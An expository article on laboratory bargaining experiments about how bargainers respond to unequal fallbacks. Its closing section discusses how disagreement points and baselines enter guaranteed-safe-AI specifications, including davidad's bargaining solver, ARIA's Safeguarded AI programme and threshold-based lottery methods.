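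A bargainer who refuses an equal split may still gain much less from a strong fallback than she could. If she has £6 to fall back on and her opponent has £2, she should get £7 under split-the-difference, but she could turn down an equal split of £5 and then settle for £6.10.

Across all pairs, with and without dominant bargaining power, favoured players got less than predicted. In free bargaining, their fallbacks averaged £4.30 and their opponents' £2.59. Splitting the difference would have given them about £5.86, but they averaged £5.60 in the deals they made. In the demand game, their fallbacks were about £1.80 higher than their opponents', but when the two players' demands were compatible, favoured players asked for only 67p more, £5.07 against £4.40. These pairs left an average of 53p of the cake unclaimed.

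### How strongly demands responded

Anbarci and Feltovich measured the response by estimating the combined effect separately for each game, with and without dominant bargaining power. They used the lowest amount each person had proposed for themselves as that person's demand when a pair failed to agree in free bargaining. The brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals, the ranges of values that the data do not rule out by the usual standard.

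| | All pairs | Agreements only |
|---|---|---|
| Demand game, no dominant power | 0.271 (0.010 to 0.531) | 0.254 (0.053 to 0.455) |
| Free bargaining, no dominant power | 0.674 (0.403 to 0.944) | 0.675 (0.466 to 0.884) |
| Demand game, dominant power | 0.700 (0.514 to 0.886) | 0.723 (0.554 to 0.891) |
| Free bargaining, dominant power | 0.820 (0.630 to 1.011) | 0.870 (0.721 to 1.020) |

In the estimates for all pairs, moving £1 of fallback from the weaker player to the stronger one raises the stronger player's demand by 27p in the demand game and 67p in free bargaining when neither player has dominant bargaining power. When one of them does, the demand rises by 70p and 82p respectively.

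Only the intervals in the last row include the predicted value of 1, so only those results are consistent with subjects using their position fully. Anbarci and Feltovich say they know of no other experiment with this result, but they warn against reading too much into a failure to reject a prediction.

The warning is justified. For all pairs, the interval in the last row barely reaches 1 and also includes 0.674, the estimate for free bargaining without dominant power. The rise from 0.674 to 0.820 could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.20). The rise from 0.675 to 0.870 among agreements is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02). This is better evidence, but it excludes the pairs that failed to agree.

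The data also don't clearly separate the two games once one player is dominant. The estimates of 0.700 and 0.820 do not differ significantly, even though one interval includes 1 and the other doesn't. The best-supported result is the change within the demand game, where the combined effect rose from 0.271 to 0.700 (p < 0.001). People respond much more to their fallbacks when an equal split would cost someone money, but it is less certain whether they ever respond fully.

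Fast coders might also have been tougher bargainers, which would make a high fallback look more powerful than it was. In their regressions, Anbarci and Feltovich therefore controlled for the number of letters each person had coded. That number had almost no effect on demands beyond its effect on the fallback.

### Full use under which rule?

Split-the-difference and deal-me-out both predict a combined effect of 1 when the favoured player's fallback is above half the cake, so an effect of 1 does not mean that she gets half the surplus. With fallbacks of £6 and £2, split-the-difference gives her £7, while deal-me-out gives her £6, which is no more than her fallback.

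The regressions cannot distinguish deal-me-out from Nash's formula because they fit one own-fallback effect and one opponent-fallback effect to both players' demands. Under deal-me-out, both shares depend only on the stronger player's fallback. The stronger player's share rises one for one with it, and the weaker player's share falls one for one. Averaged across the two players, the own effect is +0.5 and the opponent effect is −0.5, exactly as under Nash's formula. Estimating separate slopes for the stronger and the weaker player would distinguish the rules.

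The high combined effects among pairs with a dominant player are thus evidence that people stopped ignoring their fallbacks, but not that they divided the surplus equally. The distinction matters because the favoured player could press a button at any time to end free bargaining and take her fallback. Her £6 was therefore an outside option as well as the payoff she received if time ran out without a deal, and deal-me-out is the standard prediction for an outside option.

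The pairs without a dominant player are more informative because deal-me-out predicts a combined effect of 0 for them, while split-the-difference predicts 1. The estimate is about two thirds in free bargaining. In the demand game it is much closer to 0, which is consistent with either deal-me-out or a habit of asking for half.

### Earned fallbacks and silent bargaining

Anbarci and Feltovich note that they did not compare earned disagreement payoffs with assigned ones. Their 2013 experiment, which assigned disagreement payoffs at random, offers a rough comparison for pairs without a dominant player. In free bargaining, the combined effect rose from 0.567 in 2013 to 0.675 in the 2018 agreements, but in the demand game it fell from about 0.4 in 2013 to 0.271 for all pairs in 2018. If earning the disagreement payoffs made a large difference, both figures should have risen.

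The two experiments differed in other ways. For instance, subjects bargained 40 times in 2013 but only five times in 2018, and the 2018 estimates provide weak evidence that people respond more as they gain experience.

Feltovich later found a small but significant increase for earned fallbacks. This matters for the claim of full use because the interval for all pairs in free bargaining with a dominant player ends at 1.011. If assigned fallbacks had lowered the estimate by a few hundredths, with the same precision, the data would have ruled out full use there too.

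The fallbacks in the 2018 experiment were also only partly earned, because the experimenters decided who got the short words. Anbarci and Feltovich suggest that drawing attention to this could have weakened the response.

Another limit Anbarci and Feltovich mention is that subjects could not talk. They suggest that a favoured player could use messages to argue for an equal split of the surplus, but that talking could also make the players less like strangers and so push them towards an equal split of the cake.

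### Strong fallbacks in Paris and Tokyo

One situation in Navarro and Veszteg's chicken-farm experiment closely resembles dominant bargaining power in the Aberdeen experiment. Every hen laid one egg and neither owner paid tax. If they failed to agree, one owner received 90 hens and the other 30. With an equal split of 75 each, the stronger owner would have had 15 fewer hens than without an agreement, a loss of one sixth.

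In this situation, 79 per cent of agreements gave both people at least their fallback (85 per cent in Tokyo and 74 per cent in Paris). In the other 21 per cent, someone accepted less than they would have received without a deal.

In another situation the fallbacks were again 90 and 30 hens, but the stronger owner's hens laid two eggs each and the weaker owner's laid one. Without a deal, the stronger owner would have had 180 eggs to sell. The two natural ways to split equally would both have earned her less. She would have had 150 eggs if they shared the hens equally and 100 if they equalised their earnings. Slightly more than half of the agreements left one side below its fallback.

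These results suggest that an equal deal can keep its appeal even when it costs someone money, although in Aberdeen it nearly lost it. But the chicken farmers had been assigned their fallbacks, could talk, and had to work out earnings from eggs and sometimes taxes, so the two experiments cannot show which of these differences mattered. Across all their situations, Navarro and Veszteg also found that agreements responded too little to changes in the fallbacks.

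The odds of a deal were also about 40 per cent lower when equal earnings would have left one side below its fallback, allowing for other differences such as the gap between the fallbacks. In 64 per cent of the pairs that failed to agree, the person with the lower fallback refused to earn less than the other, even when the other's first offer was better than no deal. A bargainer with dominant power who insists on more than half may therefore get a better deal or no deal at all.

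### When the fallback is also a contribution

In *When Norms are Abandoned*, Pham, Jiang and Kamijo (2025) asked 114 students to choose a rule for dividing money before they knew how strong their position would be. The rules were equal division of the total, equal gains over the fallbacks (split-the-difference), and division in proportion to the fallbacks. Equal gains was the most popular, at 40 per cent, and equal division the least, at 25 per cent.

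The students then did a task moving sliders on a screen. In each pair, the better performer received 400, 500 or 600 yen and the other 100, 200 or 300 yen. The computer multiplied their combined money to give them between 1,000 and 2,000 yen to divide. If they failed to agree, each got back only what they had put in. Two people who had chosen the same rule could apply it without bargaining if neither wanted to abandon it. All other pairs bargained.

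In the demand game, 46 per cent of demands were closer to equal gains than to either of the other rules. In free bargaining the figure was 52 per cent. It is hard to tell whether players made much fuller use of their fallbacks than in 2013, because Pham and colleagues assigned each result to the nearest rule. In their example of a 2,000-yen cake with fallbacks of 400 and 100 yen, the stronger player gets 1,000 yen under equal division, 1,150 under equal gains and 1,600 under proportional division. Any amount between 1,075 and 1,375 yen is closest to equal gains. A player who got 1,080 yen would therefore count as following that rule, although she had received only 80 of the extra 150 yen it gives her. That share, 53 per cent, is close to the 2013 estimate for free bargaining.

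In their data, among people who had chosen equal division and were matched with someone who had also chosen it, those with a fallback of 400 yen abandoned it 7 per cent of the time, those with 500 yen 36 per cent, and those with 600 yen 67 per cent. The cake was always at least 1,000 yen, so an equal split always paid at least 500. It could cost money only to someone with a 600-yen fallback, and only if the cake was below 1,200. Yet people with 500 yen still abandoned it about a third of the time. These percentages come from few decisions (14 at the 400-yen level), but they suggest that support for equal division falls gradually as the fallback grows, rather than all at once when the fallback exceeds half the cake.

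Pham and colleagues also ran the demand game with and without a minute of messaging beforehand. Pairs received on average 77 per cent of the available money without messages and 91 per cent with them. Messaging clearly helped people avoid incompatible demands, though these figures don't show whether it changed how much they responded to their disagreement payoffs.

In this experiment, a person with 400 yen to fall back on had also contributed 400 yen to the cake. She might insist on getting that amount back because she could have it without a deal, or because she thought of it as hers. In the Aberdeen experiment, by contrast, the cake was £10 regardless of how many words people coded.

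In *Contributions, threats, and bargaining*, Feltovich and Nicholas (2025) registered a plan for an online demand game with 600 people that would separate the two motives. Each pair bargains over a cake worth twice the sum of its contributions, and a coin toss decides whether the larger contributor has the higher or the lower disagreement payoff. With contributions of 3 and 1, for example, the cake is 8. If the larger contributor has a disagreement payoff of 1 and the other person has one of 3, split-the-difference gives the larger contributor only 3 of the 8. If she asks for more than half, she is relying on her contribution rather than her disagreement payoff. The higher disagreement payoff is always below half the cake, so the experiment would not be a new test of dominant bargaining power.

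## Why bargainers respond less than predicted

Bargainers may respond too little to a strong fallback because they fear losing the deal, make mistakes, dislike unequal outcomes, or ask for half in the expectation that the other side will do the same. Anbarci and Feltovich's two experiments help to choose between these explanations by showing that the response is weakest in the Nash demand game, and when an equal split costs nobody money.

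### Risk aversion

Risk aversion does not reduce the combined effect, which is how much a bargainer's share changes when a pound of fallback moves from her opponent to her. It may reduce the share itself below what split-the-difference predicts, because a risk-averse bargainer will give up some money to make a deal more certain.

To see why, suppose person 1 has the utility function u(x) = −e^(−ax), where a larger a means a stronger aversion to risk. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because adding the same sum to all her payoffs does not change which gambles she would accept. If that sum is t, then

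−e^(−a(x + t)) = e^(−at) × (−e^(−ax)),

so the extra money only multiplies her utility by a constant.

If t of fallback moves from person 2 to person 1, we can compare each old deal with a new one that gives person 1 t more and person 2 t less. Person 1's payoffs rise by t both with and without a deal, so her gain from agreeing is e^(−at) times what it was. Person 2's payoffs both fall by t, so his gain is e^(bt) times what it was, where b is his aversion to risk. These factors are the same for every deal, so the deal with the largest product of gains is the one that had the largest product before, shifted by t. The combined effect is therefore exactly 1, even if one person is much more risk-averse than the other.

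Under the other common assumption, constant relative risk aversion, people become less cautious about a given sum as their payoffs rise. Moving an amount t of fallback from person 2 to person 1 then makes person 1 bolder and person 2 more cautious, so person 1's share rises by at least t. For example, suppose both people's utility is the square root of their money, and they bargain over £20. Nash's solution gives person 1 £12.20 when her fallback is £7 and person 2's is £3, and £13.34 when they are £8 and £2, so moving £1 of fallback raises her share by £1.14. Anbarci and Feltovich state both results, which hold for risk dominance as well as for Nash's solution.

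Risk aversion can thus explain why a particular person gets a poor deal, but not why deals change so little when fallbacks do. Its practical effect on bargaining also seems modest. Dickinson, in *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, measured subjects' risk aversion with lottery choices and asked what they expected to get if bargaining failed. The average subject was risk-averse but too optimistic about this fallback payoff, and optimism had the stronger effect. Risk aversion did not significantly predict how often subjects failed to agree, and there was only some evidence that more risk-averse subjects settled for less.

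An experimenter who doesn't measure beliefs could easily confuse optimism with tolerance for risk. In Dickinson's example, failing to agree pays 100 or 200 with equal probability. A risk-neutral person would accept a certain 150 instead, and a risk-averse person with square-root utility would accept about 146. But if the risk-averse person believes the chance of 200 is 54 per cent, she also holds out for about 150. In Anbarci and Feltovich's experiments, the disagreement payoffs were fixed and known, so subjects could be wrong only about what their opponents would do.

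### Random error

Subjects might know roughly what to ask for and still often make mistakes. *Quantal-response equilibrium*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, builds such errors into game theory by assuming that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. In the usual version, the probability of choosing an action is proportional to e^(λπ), where π is its expected payoff and λ measures how precisely people choose. When λ is zero, they choose at random, and as λ grows, they almost always pick the best action. They also allow for other people's errors, and in equilibrium they correctly judge how common those errors are.

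An experiment with 144 students at the University of Virginia shows how this can make demands vary less than predicted. A proposer asked for part of $10. The responder could refuse, which reduced the total to $9, and make a counter-demand. The proposer could then accept or fight. Fighting cost each of them $2, and the winner, decided by a die, took the $9. Proposers had a 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent chance of winning. With an 80 per cent chance, a fight was worth $5.20 to the proposer on average. Demands were in whole dollars, so the responder had to leave the proposer $6 and could keep $3. The proposer could therefore open by asking for $7, leaving the responder the same $3.

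| Proposer's chance of winning | Opening demand, standard theory | Opening demand, error model | Counter-demand, standard theory | Counter-demand, error model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1 | $4.77 | $9 | $7.85 |
| 40% | $3 | $5.59 | $7 | $6.46 |
| 60% | $5 | $6.80 | $5 | $4.92 |
| 80% | $7 | $8.05 | $3 | $3.51 |

The error model uses a λ of 1.11, the value that best fits the last five of the ten rounds. At that precision, someone picks the better of two options 75 per cent of the time if it is worth $1 more, and 97 per cent if it is worth $3 more. In the model, opening demands rise by $3.28 from the weakest proposer to the strongest, just over half the $6 rise in standard theory. The students' demands also rose less than standard theory predicts, although proposers asked for slightly less than the model predicts.

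Part of the reason is that responders are cautious in the error model. A weak proposer, with a 20 per cent chance of winning, loses money on average by fighting, so in standard theory the responder can claim all $9. In the error model she claims less, because the proposer might fight by mistake. He can then expect about $1 after a refusal instead of nothing, so he can open with a higher demand, an advantage that a strong proposer does not gain.

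Errors became less common with practice. The best-fitting λ was 0.76 in the first five rounds, and both sides' demands responded more to the odds in later rounds. The model predicted fights in 18 per cent of the later interactions, while standard theory predicts none. The actual rate was 22 per cent.

Anbarci and Feltovich report that quantal-response equilibrium had "at best, mixed success" with their own 2013 data. Two of their checks suggest that error cannot be the main cause. If subjects were learning to make fewer mistakes, they should have responded more in late rounds, as the Virginia students did, but the under-response persisted. Multiplying every payoff by four also multiplies the difference between a good demand and a bad one, so with the same λ, people should make far fewer mistakes over £20 than over £5. But the under-response remained when the stakes were raised.

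### Dislike of inequality

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 model assumes that people care about their own money and also dislike receiving more or less than others. With two people, person 1's utility is

u₁ = x₁ − α max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β max(x₁ − x₂, 0).

A bargainer loses α for every pound she is behind and β for every pound she is ahead. The model assumes that being behind is at least as unpleasant as being ahead, so β is no larger than α.

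Inequality aversion could explain a favoured player's modest share, since her opponent dislikes being behind and she may dislike being ahead. But the same aversion applies to their unequal fallbacks, which makes disagreement unpleasant too.

Suppose the favoured player would be ahead with or without a deal, and £1 of fallback moves to her from her opponent. Compared with any old deal, one that gives her £1 more and him £1 less widens the gap between them by £2, and the gap without a deal also widens by £2. Because the model's penalty is proportional to the gap, the two changes cancel out, and both people gain exactly as much from agreeing as before. Nash's solution therefore moves by the full £1, so the combined effect is still 1. The only exception is when the dislike of inequality is strong enough, relative to the gap in fallbacks, to make the pair split equally. A small change in the fallbacks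 then has no effect on the split.

A single pair in this model responds fully or not at all, but a mixture of pairs could still produce a partial response on average. In Anbarci and Feltovich's 2018 experiment, 42 per cent of free-bargaining agreements without a dominant player were equal splits. If those pairs ignored their fallbacks and all the others responded fully, the combined effect would be roughly 0.58, not far from the estimate of 0.675. The same calculation for the demand game gives about 0.46, but the estimate was only 0.254.

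A model can produce a partial response from every pair if the penalty grows faster than the gap. Suppose each person loses 1.8p times the square of the gap in pounds. A gap of £2 costs each about 7p, and a gap of £4 about 29p. The table gives the favoured player's share of £20 under this rule and under the original model with α at 0.25 and β at zero.

| Fallbacks | Split-the-difference | Fehr-Schmidt | Squared penalty | Implied by the 2013 estimates |
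|---|---|---|---|---|
| £6 and £4 | £11 | £10.17 | £10.58 | £10.57 |
| £7 and £3 | £12 | £11.17 | £11.14 | £11.13 |
| £8 and £2 | £13 | £12.17 | £11.68 | £11.70 |

Between the middle row and the next, the share predicted by the original model rises by £1, while the estimated share rises by 57p. The squared penalty gives the smaller rise because it makes each further pound of inequality harder to accept than the last. An experimenter who looked only at the middle row's pair of fallbacks would think the original model fitted well, because its prediction there is only 4p away from the estimated deal.

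Anbarci and Feltovich find that a simple model of concern for others can explain their main results. The calculation above shows how, but the close match in its last two columns is not evidence for a squared penalty, because one adjustable number can always be made to fit one slope. Other data make this form of the model less convincing. With the same 1.8p, the combined effect for a £5 cake would be about 0.85, because small gaps would hardly bother anyone. People would have to care about the gap as a proportion of the cake, instead of in pounds, to under-respond by a similar amount for both cakes.

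Even after that adjustment, the squared penalty does not explain the 2018 results. On a £10 cake without a dominant player, the model predicts that moving 50p of fallback to the favoured player, from £3.50 and £3 to £4 and £2.50, would raise her share by 33p. With a dominant player, moving 50p from £5.50 and £2.50 to £6 and £2 would raise it by 34p. The model therefore predicts almost the same response with or without a dominant player, but among agreements the combined effect was larger with one in both games, and nearly three times as large in the demand game.

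Direct evidence on how the penalty grows is also mixed. In an experiment by Miettinen et al. (2019), the disadvantaged side could escalate the conflict after negotiation failed, at a cost to both sides, and chance then decided the winner. The results largely fitted a model in which each further pound of disadvantage hurts less than the one before, the opposite of a squared penalty, including its prediction that people would escalate more often when the outcome was riskier. Schwaninger (2021), in *Sharing with the Powerless Third*, had two people bargain over money that they could also share with a third person who had no say. The original Fehr-Schmidt model explained the deals better than a model whose penalty grew faster than the inequality. However, the second model also had people compare themselves with the group average instead of with each person separately, so the shape of the penalty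 may not explain the difference.

### The equal split as a meeting point

Bargainers may split equally without caring about equality. Thomas Schelling called an outcome a *focal point* if people can expect each other to choose it because it stands out. Two people who must make compatible demands without talking could reasonably both ask for half, even if each would happily take more.

People treat exactly half very differently from nearly half, which suggests that an equal split is a focal point. Anbarci and Feltovich describe an experiment by Werner Güth and colleagues in which proposers could demand either 85 per cent of the cake or an alternative share, which was 45, 50 or 55 per cent depending on the treatment. Proposers demanded 85 per cent much less often when the alternative was exactly half. This is hard to explain by a dislike of inequality that increases smoothly with the size of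 the gap, because a split of 45 and 55 is almost as equal.

How often people choose an equal division also depends on the other divisions available. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining*, gave 112 people 22 bargaining problems. Each pair had two minutes per problem to agree on one of two or three fixed divisions of money, and both got nothing if they failed. They could chat as well as make proposals. When an equal division also had the largest total, nearly everyone chose it. Fewer people chose it as its total fell, and they mostly avoided it when another division paid both people more.

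In most of these problems, pairs agreed on the equal division more often when there were two unequal alternatives than when there was one. Nash's conditions rule this out, because if a deal is the best of three, removing one of the others should not make people abandon it. Galeotti and colleagues attribute the result to the equal division being a compromise between a deal that favours one person and a deal that favours the other.

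Some pairs facing two such unequal deals played rock-paper-scissors in the chat to decide who would get the larger amount. They almost always kept to the result, although nothing forced them to. They were willing to accept a very unequal outcome once they had a way to agree on it. But pairs almost never used the game when there was only one unequal alternative, so it did not settle conflicts in general.

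The fallbacks in these problems were always zero, so the results show what makes equality attractive but not how bargainers weigh it against a strong fallback. For Anbarci and Feltovich's 2018 experiment, the focal-point account predicts that once one player is dominant, the obvious agreement becomes an equal split of the surplus rather than of the cake, which would produce the full response in Nash's formula. That fits the rise in both games, although, as noted earlier, the estimates cannot distinguish an equal split of the surplus from deal-me-out.

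### Uncertainty about the other side's demand

A focal point has more influence when a wrong guess is expensive, as in the demand game. Suppose the cake is £20 and the fallbacks are £7 and £3. The favoured player can safely ask for £10. Asking for £12, her share under split-the-difference, is better only if she thinks there is less than a 40 per cent chance that her opponent will insist on half.

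She may therefore ask for half because she suspects many other people do, even if she is not generous, timid or confused. Her opponent, reasoning the same way, has less reason to accept £8, so the expectation can sustain itself. If her fallback were £9, split-the-difference would give her £13, and asking for that would be worth the risk as long as she put the chance of his insisting on half below 75 per cent. A higher fallback thus gives her less reason to ask for an equal split, even when that fallback is below half the cake. This is consistent with the Pham experiment, in which people abandoned equal division more often as their fallbacks rose.

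This risk is much smaller in free bargaining, where she can still lower her demand after a refusal.

Feltovich and Swierzbinski (2011), in *The role of strategic uncertainty in games*, varied this uncertainty directly. In their basic demand game, one player had an outside option. A second version let players chat first, without binding commitments, and a third also let them propose and accept binding contracts. Feltovich and Swierzbinski distinguish uncertainty about coordination (which of several sensible agreements the other player has in mind) from uncertainty about rationality (whether that player will act sensibly at all). Chat helps with the first kind, and a contract removes much of the second, because the other player can no longer ruin an agreement by making an odd demand.

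Feltovich and Swierzbinski found that pairs wasted less money, opted out less often and were less likely to ask for too little with chat than in the basic game. Pairs improved further on all three measures with contracts. They also agreed on fewer near-equal splits when bargaining was freer. Since the payoffs were the same in all three versions, a taste for equality cannot explain these changes on its own.

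Uncertainty alone need not weaken the response, however. Andersson, Argenton and Weibull (2018) analyse a demand game in which each player is slightly unsure what the other will ask for. If both are equally unsure, only Nash's solution remains as the uncertainty vanishes. If one is surer, that player gets a larger share of the surplus, but the combined effect is still 1. Nash's own argument for the demand game, in which players are unsure of the size of the cake, gives the same result. Uncertainty weakens the response only if unsure players expect demands to cluster at a particular split, such as half.

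### Inexperience and low pay

Binmore expects game theory to predict behavior only if the problem is reasonably simple, the rewards are adequate, and subjects have enough time for trial and error. He has long objected to experiments that don't meet these conditions. In such experiments, a poor fit between theory and results is weak evidence of how people behave once their behavior has stabilized. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton also pointed out that they had needed to work out the solution to one of their own bargaining games, so they saw no reason to expect subjects to find it unaided.

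The objection is partly valid for the 2018 experiment. Subjects bargained five times, and the experimenters paid them for two of those rounds, chosen at random. A favoured player who gave up £1 in a deal therefore lost only 40p on average. Subjects with the easier word task earned an average of £19.40 for a session of 90 to 100 minutes, and the others earned £13.34. This is reasonable pay for a student, but it does not make any single pound very important.

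This argument has less force against the 2013 experiment, where the under-response persisted through 40 rounds of practice and a fourfold increase in the stakes. The demand game is also easy to understand. But nobody has ruled out that hundreds of rounds, or stakes worth a month's wages, would produce the full response the theory predicts.

But inexperience and low pay cannot explain the differences within the 2018 experiment. Subjects had the same amount of practice and bargained over the same £10 whether or not there was a dominant player, yet in the demand game they responded more than twice as strongly when there was one. The subjects who responded that strongly had evidently understood the purpose of a fallback after a handful of rounds.

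### Preferences or coordination

Risk aversion and dislike of inequality are preferences over outcomes, so they change how much people want a deal. A focal point helps people coordinate, which is more valuable when they are unsure what the other side will demand. Random error is neither a preference nor a way to coordinate, although a bargainer who expects her opponent to make errors has one more reason to play safe. Anbarci and Feltovich do not favor fairness or focal points as the explanation, and note that both could play a role.

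Comparing procedures is one way to separate the effects of preferences from those of coordination problems. Whatever the two people's preferences are, risk dominance in the demand game selects the same deal as Nash's solution in free bargaining. If preferences explained the whole shortfall, people should respond equally weakly in both games. They responded much less in the demand game, which suggests that much of the shortfall there is a coordination problem. Preferences could account for a larger share of the smaller shortfall in free bargaining.

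A coordination problem can't explain why someone would turn down an offer that pays more than her fallback at the last possible moment. In Navarro and Veszteg's experiment, many bargaining failures involved a person with the lower fallback who refused to earn less than the other. Some may have been holding out for a better offer, so decisions in the final seconds would be more informative than first refusals.

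Experimenters could also measure preferences outside bargaining. Schwaninger had subjects divide money on their own and found that their choices were strongly correlated with the preferences implied by their bargaining. The same test with unequal fallbacks would show whether the people who share most when deciding alone also respond least to a strong fallback. If a favoured player takes £12 and leaves £8 when she decides alone, but asks for £10 in the demand game, fairness is not her reason for asking for half.

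A still simpler test would be to forbid only the exact equal split. With a £20 cake, the closest permitted split might be £10.10 to £9.90. This would make little difference to someone who dislikes inequality. But if half matters because it is the obvious place to meet, removing it should make people respond more to their fallbacks, even when those are well below half the cake.

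## How a baseline enters an AI safety specification built from several parties' preferences

In the laboratory, the experimenter sets what each bargainer gets if the two fail to agree. Designers who use a bargaining rule to decide what an AI system should do for several parties must also set a disagreement point, even if the parties never negotiate. The rule measures each party's gains from this *baseline*, so it affects who benefits from the system and by how much.

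### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Research on *guaranteed safe AI* has to deal with this problem. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) use the term for AI systems with a quantitative guarantee, such as a mathematical proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. They argue that testing alone cannot provide one, because testers can miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of release.

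Such a guarantee needs three components. A *world model* predicts the effects of the AI's outputs. A *safety specification* is a formal description of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks the AI against the specification, using the world model's predictions. In one of the paper's examples, an AI screens orders for synthetic DNA. The world model describes how molecular structures relate to disease, the specification rules out sequences that could help someone make a pathogen, and the AI has to verify that the risk from each sequence stays below a conservative limit.

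A policy π is a rule the AI uses to choose actions based on what it has observed and done so far. The specification assigns each policy π and world model m a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if the result is in a permitted range.

A verifier can prove that a policy meets the specification, but not that the people affected should accept the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to encode society's risk criteria, ideally chosen by collective deliberation. But people who agree on every prediction of the world model may still want different things from the system, and deliberation won't always resolve those differences.

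A baseline can enter a specification even if nobody bargains. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a *default utility*, which represents what is normal in the context, and an alternative event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a household normally gets 4 units of benefit from a shared service. A policy that gives it 3 units harms it if another policy would have given it more. If the designers had set the default at 2, the same policy would not harm it.

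### The bargaining solver

An earlier plan by the paper's first author gives bargaining an explicit place. In 2022, davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, described a system that would keep learning about the world separate from planning and acting in it. (The name is David Dalrymple's online handle.)

In this plan, AI services help people express their preferences in the formal language of the world model. A learning algorithm then searches for policies that do well under various weightings of those preferences. A "bargaining solver" calculates how much utility each policy would give each stakeholder and selects a bargaining solution. The solution must be *Pareto-optimal*, meaning no other policy would make one stakeholder better off without making another worse off. Finally, stakeholders receive reports on the chosen policy and on the world's status-quo trajectory,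 and decide by something like a weighted majority vote whether to deploy the policy.

The status quo thus appears in the review, where a comparison with it determines whether the parties go ahead. The solver's disagreement point, which determines how they divide the gains, is left open.

Suppose three parties now get 3 units each, and the solver proposes a policy that would give them 6, 6 and 1. The policy could win a simple majority vote against the status quo because two of the three parties would gain. Nash's rule could never select it with the status quo as the disagreement point, because the third party would lose. The status quo therefore protects each party less as the alternative in a majority vote than as the solver's disagreement point.

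For an initial period, while the AI builds large-scale infrastructure, davidad would use a different baseline and score only the effects of the AI's own actions, which requires an estimate of what would have happened without them. An answer in the discussion below the post suggests another baseline, a floor under everyone's resources that is sufficient for at least their previous standard of living. This floor is based on the past, whereas the status-quo trajectory is a forecast. If a worker's income would have fallen by a third without the system, a floor based on her previous standard of living would be well above the forecast.

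### ARIA's call for bargaining solutions

According to a note added in 2024, the post is largely outdated by the plan for Safeguarded AI. davidad went on to direct this £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. In its October 2024 call for proposals, ARIA asked which "quantitative bargaining solutions" could best deal with irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances and preferences (*Safeguarded AI*, 2024). This was one of several topics that shared £3.4 million.

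The call suggested two lines of work. One is to look for ways to combine requirements of the form "reach this state and avoid that one" into a single score for a whole course of events. The other is to develop algorithms that explore the Pareto-optimal policies and, within a reasonable number of steps, find one that implements the bargaining solution. For Nash's solution, such an algorithm would need the disagreement point as well as the list of policies.

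ARIA assigned the sociotechnical part of *Safeguarded AI* to six teams, whose subjects include law-following AI and privacy-preserving verification. A project on aggregating safety preferences, led by Markus Brill at the University of Warwick, is the closest to bargaining.

The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explains that frontier AI had progressed faster than expected. Many of the machine-learning capabilities the programme needed would soon exist anyway, so it no longer made sense to fund a separate team to develop them. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now has Nora Ammann as its director and davidad as technical adviser, and its applications focus on cybersecurity.

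Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), reports that ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and verification. She also considers timely international agreement on the original safety workflow less likely than before. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Ammann remains interested in quantitative bargaining solutions, including when nobody fully knows the stakeholders' preferences or attitudes to risk. The thesis also mentions specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to a "do-nothing counterfactual". Designers who measure harm against this counterfactual could also use it as the starting point for a bargaining rule that divides benefits, but they don't have to.

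### Thresholds in place of a baseline

Some of the work published in 2026 replaces the baseline with a minimum that each person sets. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, consider a choice between several ways to deploy an AI system, including random mixtures of them. For instance, an operator could send 90 per cent of requests to a powerful but risky model and 10 per cent to a more robust one. Each stakeholder accepts a mixture if its expected utility is at least her personal threshold. One of their examples has three stakeholders and three options:

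| | Stakeholder 1 | Stakeholder 2 | Stakeholder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of option 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Utility of option 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Utility of option 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Threshold | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

No single option is acceptable to every stakeholder. But if the operator picks an option at random, with probabilities of 25, 60 and 15 per cent, the stakeholders' expected utilities are 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32, and they all accept.

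The algorithm finds such a mixture by proposing candidates and asking stakeholders only whether they accept each one. If no mixture would satisfy everyone, it reports that none exists. This happens, for example, when one person values only option A, another values only option B, and each insists on a 60 per cent chance of getting their option. Choo and colleagues argue that the right response is then to add safer or better options.

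A threshold used in this way is a test that a mixture passes or fails. Nash's rule would instead treat the three thresholds as the disagreement point and select the mixture with the largest product of gains, which has probabilities of about 22, 62 and 16 per cent. If stakeholder 3 then lowered her threshold from 0.3 to 0.2, everyone would still accept the original mixture of 25, 60 and 15 per cent, so the algorithm could keep it. Nash's rule would reduce the probability of her favourite option from 16 to 8 per cent, and her expected utility from 0.33 to 0.26. It also requires everyone's utilities, which are much harder to find out than whether they accept a proposal.

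*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, including Brill, 2026) examines which options a society should consent to, given how much each person likes each option and which ones they find acceptable. It does not require unanimity. It gives three reasons to exclude an option: too few people approve it, it comes at the disproportionate expense of a minority, or a clearly better option is available.

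To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues let a group block an option if none of its members approve of it and they all prefer a large enough share of the other options. The smaller the group, the larger this share has to be. In a population of 100, a group of 30 must all prefer more than 70 per cent of the options, so if there are ten options, all 30 must prefer the same eight or more to the one they block. Dong and colleagues prefer a refined version in which the group's power to block also depends on how much approval the option has.

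This method has no disagreement point. A person's threshold determines only whether she approves an option, and so whether she can help block it. The result is a set of permitted options, which may be empty. If it contains many options, somebody still has to choose one later, and if the parties use Nash's rule to choose, they need a disagreement point.

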